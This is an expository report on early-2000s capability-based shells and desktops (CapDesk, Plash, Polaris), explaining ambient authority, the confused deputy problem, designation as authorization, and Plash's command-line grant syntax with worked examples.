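# Shells and desktops that give a program only the files its user names: CapDesk, Plash and Polaris

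## How an ordinary command gets access to all of its user's files

CapDesk, Plash and Polaris are three experimental systems from the early 2000s that limited which files a program could open. On an ordinary Windows or Linux desktop, a program can open any file that its user can open. Under these three systems, a program started with access to very little and gained access to a file when the user typed the file's name in a command, double-clicked its icon or picked it in an "Open" dialog. CapDesk was a whole desktop, Plash was mainly a replacement for the Unix command line, and Polaris was an add-on for Windows XP. None of them came into wide use. The idea is also relevant to a newer problem, because language models now write and run commands on people's computers, and the user is often no longer the one who types the file name.

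To see what the three systems changed, it helps to follow one command on a system that nobody has modified.

### From a typed line to an open file

Suppose that a user, Maria, opens a terminal window on a Linux machine and types:

    cat letter.txt

`cat` is a program that prints the contents of a file on the screen. The shell is the program that reads what Maria types. It splits the line at the spaces and treats the first word as the name of a program to run. The remaining words are the arguments, which the shell passes to that program as plain strings of characters when it has the operating system start `cat`. A running program is called a process, and the operating system keeps a record for each one, including which user it runs for.

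So far the `cat` process has received only the string `letter.txt`, not the file. The shell does not check whether an argument is a file name. If Maria had typed `cat -n letter.txt`, the shell would have passed `-n` and `letter.txt` in the same way, although `-n` is an instruction to number the lines.

To read the contents, `cat` requests that the operating system open the file with that name. If the request succeeds, the operating system returns a file descriptor, which *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes as a small integer that identifies the file in later calls. `cat` then reads from "descriptor 3", say, and no longer uses the name. The number has meaning only inside one process. The current Unix standard (The Open Group, 2024) defines it as unique per process, so descriptor 3 in `cat` and descriptor 3 in a web browser will usually refer to different files.

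Maria can get the same text on her screen another way:

    cat < letter.txt

Here the shell opens the file itself, then starts `cat` with the open file as descriptor 0, which programs conventionally read for input, so `cat` never receives the file's name.

### The check on the user

When `cat` tries to open `letter.txt` by name, Unix checks whether to allow it. Every user has an identification number. Unix marks each new file with its owner's number and nine bits, which separately allow or forbid reading, writing and executing for the owner, the owner's group and everybody else. Every process also has a user number. The login procedure gives Maria's number to her shell, and every program the shell starts inherits it.

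The manual of the GNU Project, whose software makes up much of a Linux system, gives the rule for comparing them. If the process's user number matches the file's owner, the owner's bits decide. Failing that, a matching group brings the group's bits into play, and otherwise the bits for everybody else apply. The rule has no term for which program is running or for what the user typed. Applied to Maria's command, it gives these results:

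| Request by the `cat` process | Part of Maria's command? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `letter.txt` | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the private key she uses to log in to other machines | No | Allowed |
| Delete everything in her `Photos` directory | No | Allowed |
| Read another user's private diary | No | Refused |

The real `cat` does not do what the middle two rows describe. A tampered copy could, and so could a more complicated program, such as a document viewer, if a malicious file exploited a bug in it. Stricter file permissions do not prevent this. Maria can make her private key readable only by its owner, which keeps out other users of the machine, but `cat` runs with Maria's permissions and can still read the key.

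Windows produces the same result through a different mechanism. At log-on it checks the password and creates an access token, which records the account's identifier, groups and privileges. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs for that user has a copy of the token, and Windows uses it to identify the user whenever the process interacts with a protected object such as a file. Windows also has a function for making a token with fewer rights, which could be used to start a program with less access, but the normal way of launching programs doesn't use it.

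The arrangement suited the machines it came from. Ritchie and Thompson were describing a computer that many people shared, where the obvious danger was one user reading or spoiling another's work, and they remark that its utilities and games were "all written locally". A desktop machine today mostly has one user and many programs written by strangers. The check still protects users from each other, but a machine with one user has little need for that. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, gives the example of a word processor saving a document. The operating system checks that the user may write to the file, but has no way to check whether the user asked for this particular write. Phone systems often reduce the problem by giving each app its own identity, but it persists on the desktop. University of Virginia course slides from spring 2026 still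 list uploading and deleting all of a user's files among the things a typical program may do.

### Ambient authority, least authority and capabilities

Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because of who started it, without anyone granting it for the task. `cat` has ambient authority over Maria's key and her photographs. In *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, Langley (2005) gives the example of the text editor he was using to write his report, which could open his secret key-ring and email it to someone because his account could do both. Langley says ambient authority exists when a program's zone of access is larger than it needs to be, while this report defines it by where the access comes from. The two definitions nearly always cover the same cases, because the access that comes with an account doesn't depend on what the task needs.

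The opposing principle, least authority, is that a program should have only the access its current job needs. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate it with the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file the user specifies. But it runs with all of its user's access, so it could search the user's email for secrets to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. Miller and Shapiro's central complaint is that the operating system is working as specified, which makes the specification itself at fault.

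Taking away the excess is hard when a program opens files by name. With `cat letter.txt`, the program gets a string and has to open the file itself, so it must be able to open whatever Maria might name, which could be any file she has. Miller and Shapiro conclude that the least authority of a program used in this way "still includes all of your authority to the file system". With `cat < letter.txt`, the open descriptors the program receives are enough, and it could work without access to any of Maria's other files, but Unix still gives it her user number.

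Fixing the list of permitted files before the program starts does not solve this problem either. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) point out in *The Structure of Authority* that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs. For example, a word processor needs one document now and another in ten minutes, and nobody can say in advance which.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. Langley compares it with more familiar things that do only part of this. A file name identifies a file, but it gives no right to the file, and anyone can type any name. A user number gives rights, and a process cannot simply invent one, but it does not identify a particular file. When `cat` opens a file by name, the name comes from the program and the right comes from the user number, and nothing links the two.

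File descriptors come close to being capabilities, and ordinary Unix has had them from early on. A descriptor refers to one open file and is sufficient to use it. The number itself is an index into a table that the operating system keeps for that process, so a program that makes up a different number gains no new file. Miller and Shapiro note the irony that today's systems grant access in both ways, by account and by descriptor, and that people describe only the first as access control. (Linux also has something it calls "capabilities", which are slices of the administrator's power, such as the right to send signals to other users' processes. Langley excludes them, because they name no object.)

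A program can get a capability by creating the object itself, by receiving the reference from another program that already holds it, or by having it from the start, which Habitat Chronicles calls endowment. Endowment matters because nearly every real program needs fonts, libraries and settings that no user would think to name.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish two meanings of "access": permission, which is what a program may do directly, and authority, which is everything it can bring about, either directly or through other programs. In their example, a program called Alice may read the file `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Unix machine, and a program called Bob may not. But Alice may send messages to Bob, and does send Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to.

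A program's authority can be much wider than its permission. A sandbox is any arrangement that runs a program with less access than its user has. One sandbox might let a program write only to Maria's `.bashrc`, the list of commands her shell runs whenever she opens a new terminal. The program could still add a line there that deletes the photographs, and the next shell Maria opens would run that line with all of her access. The sandbox therefore hardly limits the program's authority.

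So a list of the files a program may open does not settle what the program can do. One cautious method is to assume that every program able to pass something along will do so, and check whether any chain of permissions leads from the program to the file. This can reliably rule access out, but otherwise shows only that access may be possible. Examining how the programs in between behave can give a more precise answer. If Alice only ever tells Bob how many lines the file has, that number is all he can learn from her. Miller and Shapiro complain that three decades of formal work on security had kept to the cautious method, and so had declared impossible some policies that a trustworthy program in the middle can enforce. They also observe that the older and better-known "principle of least privilege" does not specify whether to minimise a program's permissions or what it can do.

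### The confused deputy

Ambient authority also causes trouble when the program is neither malicious nor under an attacker's control. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which calls it a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, collected statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the company gave it the right to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The customer had no right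 to access that file, but the compiler could not distinguish the customer's authority from the authority the company had given it.

None of the obvious fixes was adequate. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reason to use them. A check for the billing file alone would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two. In his preferred solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and receives another from the customer for the output file. It then uses the matching capability to write to each file. A customer who cannot open the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

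Unix file descriptors allow something similar. UT Austin's lecture on Hardy's problem, *The Confused Deputy*, describes a separate launcher, with little authority of its own, that opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. This does not make a badly written program safe, because, as Langley concedes, a program holding two capabilities can still use the wrong one. He thinks this mistake is much less likely when the program has to pick one explicitly.

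### CapDesk, Polaris and Plash, 2002 to 2006

The builders of the three systems knew this literature, and some had helped write it. Miller, for example, worked on both the theory and Polaris.

- **About 2002.** Combex, a small software company, built CapDesk, which Miller, in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis, calls "a virus-safe desktop built in E". E is a programming language designed around capabilities. It runs on Java, so CapDesk sat on top of an existing operating system and did not depend on a particular one.
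- **October 2004.** At a conference in Belgium, Miller and colleagues presented CapDesk and Polaris as two working systems. Polaris was a prototype from HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard, for Windows XP. ERights, the website of the E project, credits it to Marc Stiegler, Alan Karp, Ka-Ping Yee and Mark Miller, and describes it as applying the lessons of CapDesk to existing programs.
- **7 December 2004.** Mark Seaborn's Plash, a shell for GNU/Linux, joined the software-hosting site Savannah. The project page, Savannah's *Plash*, promises that it works on nearly all existing Linux programs without changes to them.
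- **7 January 2005.** Seaborn (2005), in *Plash 1.5 released*, announced that the shell would now pass files to programs as read-only unless the user indicated otherwise.
- **June 2005.** People at Hewlett-Packard began using an early version of Polaris in their daily work.
- **21 March 2006.** Seaborn (2006), in *Plash 1.16 released*, reported that a rewritten file dialog now worked with many more graphical programs, Firefox and Inkscape among them.
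- **June 2006.** HP Labs released a beta version of Polaris.

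## Treating the naming of a file as permission to use it

In CapDesk, Plash and Polaris, a user who picks out a file for a program to work on also gives the program permission to use it. Picking out a particular file, by typing its name, clicking it or choosing it in a dialog, is called designation. In these systems it produces a grant, which is access to a particular file or directory given to one run of a program. Miller and colleagues argue for this design by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file.

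### Two ways to copy a file

With Maria's files in place of theirs, the commands are:

    cp letter.txt backup.txt
    cat < letter.txt > backup.txt

The `cp` command works like this:

1. The shell starts `cp` and passes it two strings, `letter.txt` and `backup.txt`.
2. `cp` requests that the operating system open `letter.txt` for reading. The system checks Maria's user number against the file and allows it.
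3. `cp` requests `backup.txt` for writing, and the system makes the same kind of check.
4. `cp` copies the contents across.

With `cat`, the shell does the opening:

1. The shell opens `letter.txt` for reading and `backup.txt` for writing. It creates `backup.txt` if there is no such file and empties it if there is.
2. The shell starts `cat` with these open files as descriptors 0 and 1, and with no arguments at all.
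3. `cat` reads from descriptor 0 and writes to descriptor 1 until the text runs out.

Maria typed the same two names both times. `cp` receives the names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file she might name, just as `cat letter.txt` did. Miller and colleagues call this requirement "so broad as to make achieving security hopeless". With `cat` this time, the shell opens both files before the program starts, so `cat` needs only the right to read one file and write the other.

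Ordinary Unix runs both programs with all of Maria's access, but a better system could take away nearly all of `cat`'s access and the copy would still succeed.

The arrows in the `cat` command mark which file to read and which to overwrite, but nothing in `cp letter.txt backup.txt` does, so the user has to know that `cp` writes to its last argument. If `backup.txt` were a directory, `cp` would put a copy called `letter.txt` inside it, which `cat` could not do because it never receives that name. Miller observes that ordinary shells already have the `cat` style, so shells built for least authority differ from them mainly by dropping the `cp` style. But many Unix programs take file names as arguments, so Plash had to find a way to keep them usable.

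### The argument, and how it differs from a fixed sandbox

Stated generally, the argument has four premises:

- The user already picks out the files that the job needs.
- The program cannot fake that act.
- Those files are nearly all that the job needs.
- Whatever else the program needs is the same on every run, so somebody can settle it in advance.

If all four hold, a system can start each program with almost no access, give it each file the user picks and refuse everything else, without asking the user to make any extra decisions.

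The access a program gets on every run, such as to its libraries and fonts, is fixed in advance and called its installation endowment. Even `cat` needs one, because it cannot start without its own program file and the standard library.

Many sandboxes grant only fixed access. Nobody can list in advance the files Maria will edit, so the rule for her text editor might allow everything in `Documents`, which lets the editor read her tax return while she writes a letter. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, adds that such rules have finite detail, so they only approximate what the user wants. When naming a file grants access to it, fixed rules are needed only for the program's endowment.

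### Why permission prompts work badly

A sandbox could also start with narrow rules and prompt Maria whenever a program requests more access, with a question such as "May this program open `letter.txt`?" Miller and colleagues expect this to produce so many dialog boxes that the system becomes unusable. Yee calls this approach security by admonition, as opposed to security by designation, and argues that it also protects people poorly. The prompts interrupt people in the middle of other tasks, so they come to see security as an obstacle and learn to dismiss the boxes quickly. People also lack the context to answer well. Maria knows why she picks a file herself, but she may have no idea why a program requests one.

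Suppose that Maria opens thirty files a day and the system shows a confirmation box for each. She has just chosen the file herself, so "yes" is always the right answer, and she can safely click it without reading. When a malicious program requests her private key, the box looks the same, and she has had months of practice at clicking "yes". Seaborn (2005) wrote to the developers of the graphical toolkit Gtk, in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, that asking for confirmation "just trains the user to press OK". Yee's example is Microsoft Outlook, which at the time showed a virus warning for every attachment. The warning offered to open the file or save it to disk, and anyone who saved it would presumably open it from there.

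Yee and Seaborn reasoned about design without measuring anything. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which people learned to click through prompts. It also notes that the iPhone generally asked only the first time an app wanted a resource, which spared people repeated prompts but made a single "yes" close to permanent permission.

### How much users already pick out

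A user who types a name, double-clicks an icon or chooses from a dialog clearly designates a file. It is harder to establish how much of a program's access begins with such an act, and the nearest count covers phone resources, not files. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps, half paid and half free, and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, the microphone and the contact list. In 89 of these (62%), the app needed the resource only in direct response to something the user did. Another 23 needed access at other times, as when a weather app checks the phone's location on a schedule. The other 31 either were unrelated to the app's main purpose, such as advertising, or could not be classified. Without those 31, the share that began with a user action is 79%. For files, the share would probably be higher for a word processor and lower for a compiler.

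The same researchers surveyed 186 people, mostly men, about when an app can use a resource and when it should be able to. Most believed that an app can't use the camera or send text messages until they press the relevant button. So people may already think of the button as granting permission, even on systems where it doesn't. However, most thought that an app could get their location at any time, and most thought that it shouldn't be able to.

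Users can pick out a file without having a way to show what they want done with it. Yee points out that a double-click on Windows and the Mac either displays a document or starts a program, and that email worms such as MyDoom spread because people who meant to read an attachment ran it instead. Yee's remedy was to let a double-click start programs only from the Applications folder and just display files anywhere else.

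A user who types a wildcard may grant access to files she doesn't realize she has named. If Maria types `cat *.txt`, the shell replaces the pattern with a list of every matching name before it starts `cat`. The system can therefore determine exactly which files to grant, but they may include a `passwords.txt` that Maria forgot was in the directory.

Recursive commands give a program access to even more files. `grep -r invoice Documents` searches every file below `Documents`, including any that somebody else put there. Designation still keeps the program away from `Photos`, and a system that separates reading from writing can stop it from changing anything. But the protection depends on how narrowly people name what they need. If Maria runs the same search on her whole home directory, she gives the program her private key too.

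### Fake choices and deceived users

On an ordinary desktop, a program can easily fake the user's choice of file. The "Open" dialog is usually part of the program's own process, and the program opens the file by name after the dialog closes. Seaborn explains that a system watching from outside receives only a request to open `~/sensitive-file.txt`. The request looks the same whether the user picked that name or the program made it up. The dialog therefore has to run in a separate, trusted process, called a powerbox. For a typed command, the shell can serve as the powerbox, since it reads the line before the program starts.

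Roesner and colleagues designed a trustworthy button, which the operating system owns and a program includes in its window. The system accepts only clicks from a physical device. It also ignores clicks unless the button is completely visible and has stayed in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops a program from moving it under the pointer just before a click. Among published browser security bugs that involved access to the user's own data and devices, they estimated that the design would have ruled out 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.

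No such precaution stops a program's author from tricking the user into a real choice. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the noughts are buttons that share the player's location. A similar trick for files is a game that prompts Maria to select her private key to continue. They answer that permission prompts are open to the same tricks, and that a company caught doing this would face legal action. The prospect of legal action is little reassurance when the program's author is anonymous. A better reply is that designation limits the loss, since Maria gives away her key, which is serious, but not the rest of her files.

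Yee reached a similar limit with phishing, in which a forged email leads people to a fake website. Software cannot determine whether someone who visits paypai.com meant to go to paypal.com. Because there is no designation to rely on, Yee falls back on warnings that inform people without interrupting them. For example, text typed into a form could turn red if the user has never given that site a name.

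### Files that nobody names

Suppose Maria opens a report that includes a chart stored in a separate file. The report's author named that file, not Maria. Granting linked files automatically would be unsafe, because the author may be a stranger and the link may lead to Maria's private key. Her word processor would then be using her authority on a stranger's instructions, which is the confused deputy problem again. Maria can pick out the chart as well, or grant a directory that holds both files, but either option adds a step that an ordinary desktop doesn't require. Polaris had this problem with linked spreadsheets.

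Other programs, such as search tools and disk utilities, have to find files the user hasn't named. Yee accepts that designating files one at a time is impractical for these programs, and proposes a special "Disk Tools" folder. Installing a program there would give it access to the whole disk. The user still grants this access deliberately, but any program that gets into the folder has the same broad access as before. Background programs pose a related problem because they act without any accompanying user action. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends authorizing background use of resources separately, perhaps when the app starts, and suggests that resources used mostly in response to the user may need no dialog.

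Miller and colleagues consider the email client the worst case among programs that ordinary people use regularly. It needs a dangerous combination of access, and they would grant some of it, such as the connection to the mail server, by fixed configuration. Yee would narrow this access by treating recipients like files. When the user chose a name from the system's address book, the program would get the right to send mail to that person and nobody else.

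The email client shows that a fixed installation endowment need not be small. Yee would give each program a limited scratch space as well as its own files, and most programs need somewhere to save their settings. Even this modest endowment may matter more than it seems to, because a program that can save data and read it back later can keep a copy of every document it receives, long after each grant has ended. If the endowment also includes the network, the program can send those copies off the machine.

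### Yee's design principles

Yee had already drawn up ten guidelines for secure interfaces in 2002. The table applies them to grants of files.

| Guideline | What it requires of a system that grants files |
|---|---|
| Path of least resistance | The usual way to open a file is also the safest |
| Appropriate boundaries | The interface separates things that matter to the user, such as reading a file and running it |
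| Explicit authorization | A program gains a file only through an act that the user understands as granting it |
| Visibility | The user can easily check which programs have access to which files |
| Revocability | The user can easily withdraw a grant, where withdrawal is possible |
| Expected ability | The interface does not lead users to think they have powers they lack |
| Trusted path | No program can imitate or tamper with the dialog that makes grants |
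| Identifiability | Different files look different, and the same file always looks the same |
| Expressiveness | The user can set the limits they want, such as reading without writing |
| Clarity | The effect of a choice is apparent before the user makes it |

In Yee's judgement, most aspects of CapDesk met all of these except visibility and revocability. Both omissions are serious in a system that grants access silently, because users who never have to approve anything may lose track of what each program can reach. In *Making policy decisions disappear into the user's workflow*, Karp and Stiegler (2010) later concluded that earlier designs had interrupted people because those designs gave them no way to see and change current decisions. Once the interface let users do both, they report, they could reliably infer what people wanted from their ordinary actions.

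### Central policy

Treating the naming of a file as permission leaves the decision to the user, which an employer may not want. Suppose Maria's company forbids anyone to give the payroll file to a program that uploads data. If she picks the file for such a program in a dialog, the system still treats her choice as permission. When Seaborn described his file dialog to the Gtk developers, Federico Mena Quintero, one of the developers, pointed him to a proposal for locking the dialog down. Seaborn replied that this was almost the opposite of his scheme. The lock-down restricted the user and relied on the application to enforce it, while he wanted to restrict the application on the user's behalf.

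Miller and colleagues argue against central policy by borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no single body has the local knowledge needed to coordinate everybody's plans. In the same way, no administrator can know what every program needs at every moment, but Maria knows which letter she is about to edit. This is a good reason not to have administrators work out the least authority each program needs. It is a much weaker argument against prohibitions, because an administrator can know that payroll data must stay inside the company without knowing what Maria is working on.

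The two approaches can also work together. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the organisation first decides what each person's account can reach, and people can then pass on to their programs only the access they have themselves. Roesner and colleagues propose that each program declare the most access it might need, so that the system can hold it to that limit.

Neither limit solves the payroll problem if Maria needs the payroll file for one job and the uploading program for another. Keeping the two apart requires a rule about where data may go, and granting one file to one program doesn't set such a rule. Yee considers such disputes to be disagreements between people about policy and leaves them out of scope, giving the example of music distributors who want copying restrictions that listeners find unreasonable.

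## How Plash's command line turned arguments into file access

To copy her letter under Plash, Maria types `cp letter.txt => backup.txt`. The arrow, which an ordinary `cp` command lacks, gives `cp` write access to the name that follows it. `cp` still receives the same two strings as on any other Unix system, so it runs unmodified.

The Plash shell reads the whole command line before it starts a program and uses it to build the program's file namespace, the tree of file names that the program can use. When Maria runs `cp`, its namespace contains only the two files she named and a few system directories, so it cannot open her other files.

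### Reading, writing and plain text

A file name by itself lets a program read that file. In *New toy*, a blog post about trying Plash, the programmer Leonard describes running three commands on a file called `text`. `cat text` worked as it does in an ordinary shell. `rm text`, which would normally delete the file, failed with "Permission denied", but `rm => text` succeeded.

Sometimes a program needs a file that should not appear among its arguments. For names after a plus sign, the shell grants access but passes nothing to the program. Leonard used this with `make`, which builds software by following instructions stored in the current directory:

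    make 'all' + => .

The word `all` tells `make` which job to do. It is in quotation marks because the shell would otherwise treat it as a file name. The dot is Unix shorthand for the current directory, and the arrow before it makes that directory and everything below it writable. Options that start with a hyphen, such as `-o`, are unquoted in Plash's examples.

A command for `gcc`, the GNU C compiler, uses most of this at once. On an ordinary system, `gcc -c foo.c -o foo.o` translates the source file `foo.c` into machine code and saves the result as `foo.o`. The Plash version is:

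    gcc -c foo.c => -o foo.o + .

`gcc` receives the strings `-c`, `foo.c`, `-o` and `foo.o`, exactly as before. Its access to files is as follows:

| Files | What `gcc` can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `foo.c` | Read | Bare name |
| `foo.o` | Read, write, create, replace, delete | Name after the arrow |
| The current directory and everything below it | Read | Dot after the plus sign |
| `/usr`, `/lib`, `/bin`, `/etc` | Read | Default grant |
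| `/dev/null` (discards whatever a program writes to it) and `/dev/tty` (the terminal) | Read and write | Default grant |

The dot is there because C source files name other files, called headers, that the compiler must also read. Maria does not type those names, so the shell cannot grant the headers one by one. The dot grants the whole directory instead, which makes the separate grant for `foo.c` redundant and lets `gcc` read everything else in the directory. If Maria compiles in her home directory, a tampered compiler could read her private key, though `foo.o` is the only file on disk it could copy the key into.

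### The default grants

*Plash 1.7 released* (Seaborn, 2005) divides the files a process uses into those passed to it as parameters and those it is "in some sense 'linked with'", such as libraries and settings. The command line determines the first set. The second set is the program's installation endowment, which Plash fills with the same few directories for every program. Plash therefore applies least authority to the user's home directory but not to system files.

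A uniform endowment lets people use a program without registering it first. Seaborn wanted Plash to be almost a drop-in replacement for Bash, the usual Linux shell, with command lines that were "not *too* different".

The defaults give some programs too much access and others too little. They include `/etc/passwd`, so Miller and Shapiro's Bob could have read it under Plash without Alice's help. They leave out the settings files in Maria's home directory, so a program starts without her preferences unless she adds those files after a plus sign. They also had no `/tmp`, where `gcc` and many other programs normally keep temporary files. In July 2005, Seaborn was still considering a private `/tmp` for each program (*Plash 1.9*).

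The shell also sets a command's current directory, but only if that directory is visible in the command's namespace. Otherwise the shell leaves it undefined, and any relative file name produces an error. Seaborn (2006), in *executable objects and cwd*, explains that silently moving the program to another directory instead might make it open the wrong files.

### Files and slots

On ordinary Unix, the right to create or delete a file belongs to the directory that holds it. Letting `gcc` create `foo.o` therefore means letting it create and delete anything else in the same directory. Plash grants this right for one name at a time, using a location called a slot, where a program may create or delete a file, a directory or a symbolic link (a name that redirects to another name).

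The arrow grants a slot, so `gcc` can create `foo.o`, and `rm => text` works because deleting a file changes its directory entry, not its contents. A program with write access to a file but not to its slot can change the file's contents but cannot remove or replace the file.

Seaborn at first got this distinction wrong in Plash's defaults, which gave every program `/dev/null` and `/dev/tty` as slots. This did no harm as long as the person running the shell had no right to delete them. An administrator does have that right, so a malicious program started from an administrator's Plash shell could have deleted or replaced `/dev/null` for every program on the machine. Seaborn fixed this by granting the two devices as files (Seaborn 2005, *Plash 1.11*).

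### How the rules changed during 2005

The earliest versions made every named file writable. Version 1.5 made read-only access the default in January 2005. Seaborn acknowledged at the time that in a command such as `blah a => a/b`, the program could read the directory `a` but could not write to `a/b` inside it.

Version 1.6 followed eleven days later and let the user place a file at a path that did not exist on the disk:

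    gcc -c /arg/foo.c=(F bar.c) => -o out.o

Here `gcc` receives the name `/arg/foo.c` and finds the contents of `bar.c` there, although the machine has no directory called `/arg`. The same notation can supply the missing temporary directory, as in `+ /tmp=(F ~/new-tmp)`. But Seaborn (2005) points out in *Plash 1.6 released* that a file attached with an equals sign does not become read-only, even to the left of the arrow. In this example `gcc` could overwrite `bar.c`, which would surprise a reader who had learned that only the arrow grants write access.

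Version 1.8, in May, changed how the arrow and the plus sign combine. Until then the plus sign had bound more tightly, so Plash would have read `-o foo.o + .` in the `gcc` command as a single group after the arrow and made the whole current directory writable. From 1.8 the arrow's effect stops at the plus sign, so the directory stays read-only. Seaborn (2005), in *Plash 1.8*, says the change came "out of practical experience of using the shell".

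The gap from version 1.5 now affected the `gcc` command, because under the new rule it needed a writable file inside a read-only directory. Judging by the release notes, the command could not have written `foo.o` until version 1.9 closed the gap in July. So it probably gave too much access until May, failed for about seven weeks, and only then did what it appears to do.

### Executable objects

Plash 1.7 let a user replace the default grants for a particular program. Seaborn's example is `oggenc`, which converts sound recordings to a compressed format and has no use for `/etc` or most of `/usr`. With the name `encode` for the new command, the definition is:

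    def encode = capcmd exec-object '/usr/bin/oggenc'
      /x=(mkfs /lib /usr/lib /usr/bin/oggenc)

It works in three steps:

1. `mkfs` makes a directory that exists only inside Plash and contains the program and its libraries.
2. `exec-object` combines this directory with the program into an executable object, which is something other programs can run as if it were an ordinary program file. A background process stands behind it.
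3. `capcmd` hands the shell a reference to the object, and `def` names it `encode`.

Maria then types `encode song.wav => -o song.ogg`. The shell sends the object the arguments and a namespace that contains only the two sound files. The object merges that namespace with its own directory and starts `oggenc` in the result.

An executable object comes with access to its own files, so its caller needs no access to them. Unix setuid programs are similar in that they run with their owner's access instead of their caller's, but Plash does not support them. Hardy's compiler could have been an executable object with access to the statistics file and none of the company's other files. A customer who asked for debugging output in the billing file would then have got an error, because neither the customer nor the compiler could reach that file.

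A customer could still put the statistics file at risk by typing its name in quotation marks. This passes the name as text without granting access to the file, and the compiler would then open the file with its own access. Seaborn concedes that unmodified Unix programs are "confusable" in this way. A file name may also refer to different files in the caller's namespace and the object's, in which case the program may not work.

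Executable objects could also pass files to a program already running. In version 1.11, Maria could define `edit_file` as an object connected to an open window of the text editor XEmacs. Typing `edit_file => foo.txt &` added `foo.txt` to XEmacs's namespace and made the editor open it. Other shells could use the same object once she had published it. Seaborn called this arrangement "fairly awkward" and expected a file dialog to improve on it. The arrangement worked only with XEmacs, because GNU Emacs failed to start under Plash with a "Memory exhausted" error.

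A tight definition takes work to write. Seaborn suggested running `ldd`, a standard tool that lists the libraries a program uses, and put off building tools that would write the definition automatically. Executable objects also had problems. If the user pressed Ctrl-Z to pause one, the shell did not notice and gave no new prompt. `exec-object` stopped working altogether at some point, and Seaborn repaired it in March 2006.

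### Starting a child with less access

A program running under Plash can also give up some of its access before starting another program. The Unix command `chroot` makes a chosen directory look like the top of the file tree. Normally only an administrator can use it, because an ordinary user could put a setuid program in the chosen directory beside doctored libraries, and the program would run the user's code with its owner's access. Plash has no setuid programs, so version 1.5 could offer `chroot` to everyone.

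Plash's version gets a reference to the chosen directory from the process that handles file requests. It then has that process create a new handler with this directory as its root, and replaces its own handler with the new one. After that, neither the program nor anything it starts can name a file outside the directory.

However, existing Unix programs do not restrict their children in this way. When Maria runs `make 'all' + => .`, `make` starts compilers and other tools, and each of them can write to the whole directory. The shell limits what `make` and its children can reach together, but when `make` runs `gcc`, `gcc` is not held to the narrow grants it gets when run directly from the shell.

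### plash-exec and pola-run

The notation of the Plash shell suits a person at a keyboard, and Seaborn meant people to write its commands by hand. For scripts and other programs he proposed a separate tool, `plash-exec`, which he released in the second half of 2005 as `pola-run`. ("POLA" stands for the principle of least authority.) Seaborn (2005), in *Plash 1.14*, describes it as a "programmatic command line interface" and an alternative to the shell. The `gcc` command becomes:

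    pola-run --prog=gcc -B -a=-c -fa=foo.c -a=-o -faw=foo.o -f=.

`-B` turns on default grants, `-a` adds a string to the arguments, and `-f` grants a file for reading. The letters combine, so `-fa=foo.c` grants `foo.c` and passes its name. The `w` in `-faw=foo.o` adds write access. The final `-f=.` grants the current directory without passing its name. Another option, `-t`, makes a file appear under a different name.

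Few people would want to type this, but a program can generate it reliably. The command specifies each grant explicitly, so the program doesn't have to determine which words need quotation marks or how an arrow and a plus sign group together. The tool also works from ordinary Bash scripts, so users don't have to change shells.

People still made mistakes with the command line. Toby Murray wrote a script that searched a directory tree and produced a separate grant for every directory. Seaborn replied in *Experimenting with Plash 1.15* (2006) that one grant for the top directory already covered everything below it. In July 2006, in *Python bindings for Plash*, Seaborn offered programmers a way to set up a program's access from Python, which he considered much more flexible than `pola-run`.

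The `gcc` example later broke again. A user who copied it from the manual into Plash 1.18 got the error "Unrecognised argument: --prog=gcc". Seaborn (2008) explains in *Example has too many ='s* that `pola-run` accepted the equals sign when he first wrote it in C, but stopped accepting it when he rewrote it in Python.

### What a person had to type

Applied to some everyday commands, Plash's rules give these results:

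| Ordinary shell | Plash shell | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| `cat letter.txt` | `cat letter.txt` | Nothing |
| `ls` (lists the current directory) | `ls .` | The directory's name |
| `grep -r invoice Documents` | `grep -r 'invoice' Documents` | Quotation marks |
| `rm letter.txt` | `rm => letter.txt` | An arrow |
| `gcc -c foo.c -o foo.o` | `gcc -c foo.c => -o foo.o + .` | An arrow, a plus sign and a dot |
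| `make all` | `make 'all' + => .` | Quotation marks, a plus sign, an arrow and a dot |

Commands that only read files named on the command line take almost no extra work from the user. Commands that write files take more, and programs that find their own files take the most, because the user has to know what the program will look for. Graphical programs also need access to the display. Once the user has turned that on in the shell's options, they can open a document by typing `xpdf foo.pdf` as usual. Seaborn left the option off by default because the display system of the time let one program interfere with another.

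Leonard's attempt to run the file manager ROX-Filer with a view of one directory, `Projects`, shows how quickly the extras pile up:

    rox -n + .cache ~/.Xauthority .config .icons Projects => /tmp

A user would think to name only `Projects`. The program needs the other five entries to run, but most of its users don't know enough about it to work them out.

A forgotten mark usually causes an error rather than a leak, which is the safer failure. But errors push people towards granting wider access. Someone who has twice left out a header file or an output file will learn that `+ => .` prevents most of these errors. Users can also bypass Plash's restrictions entirely by starting a line with two exclamation marks, which runs the command in the ordinary Unix way, with all of the user's access. This is the quickest fix for any command that fails, and a habit of using it would resemble the habit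 of clicking "yes".

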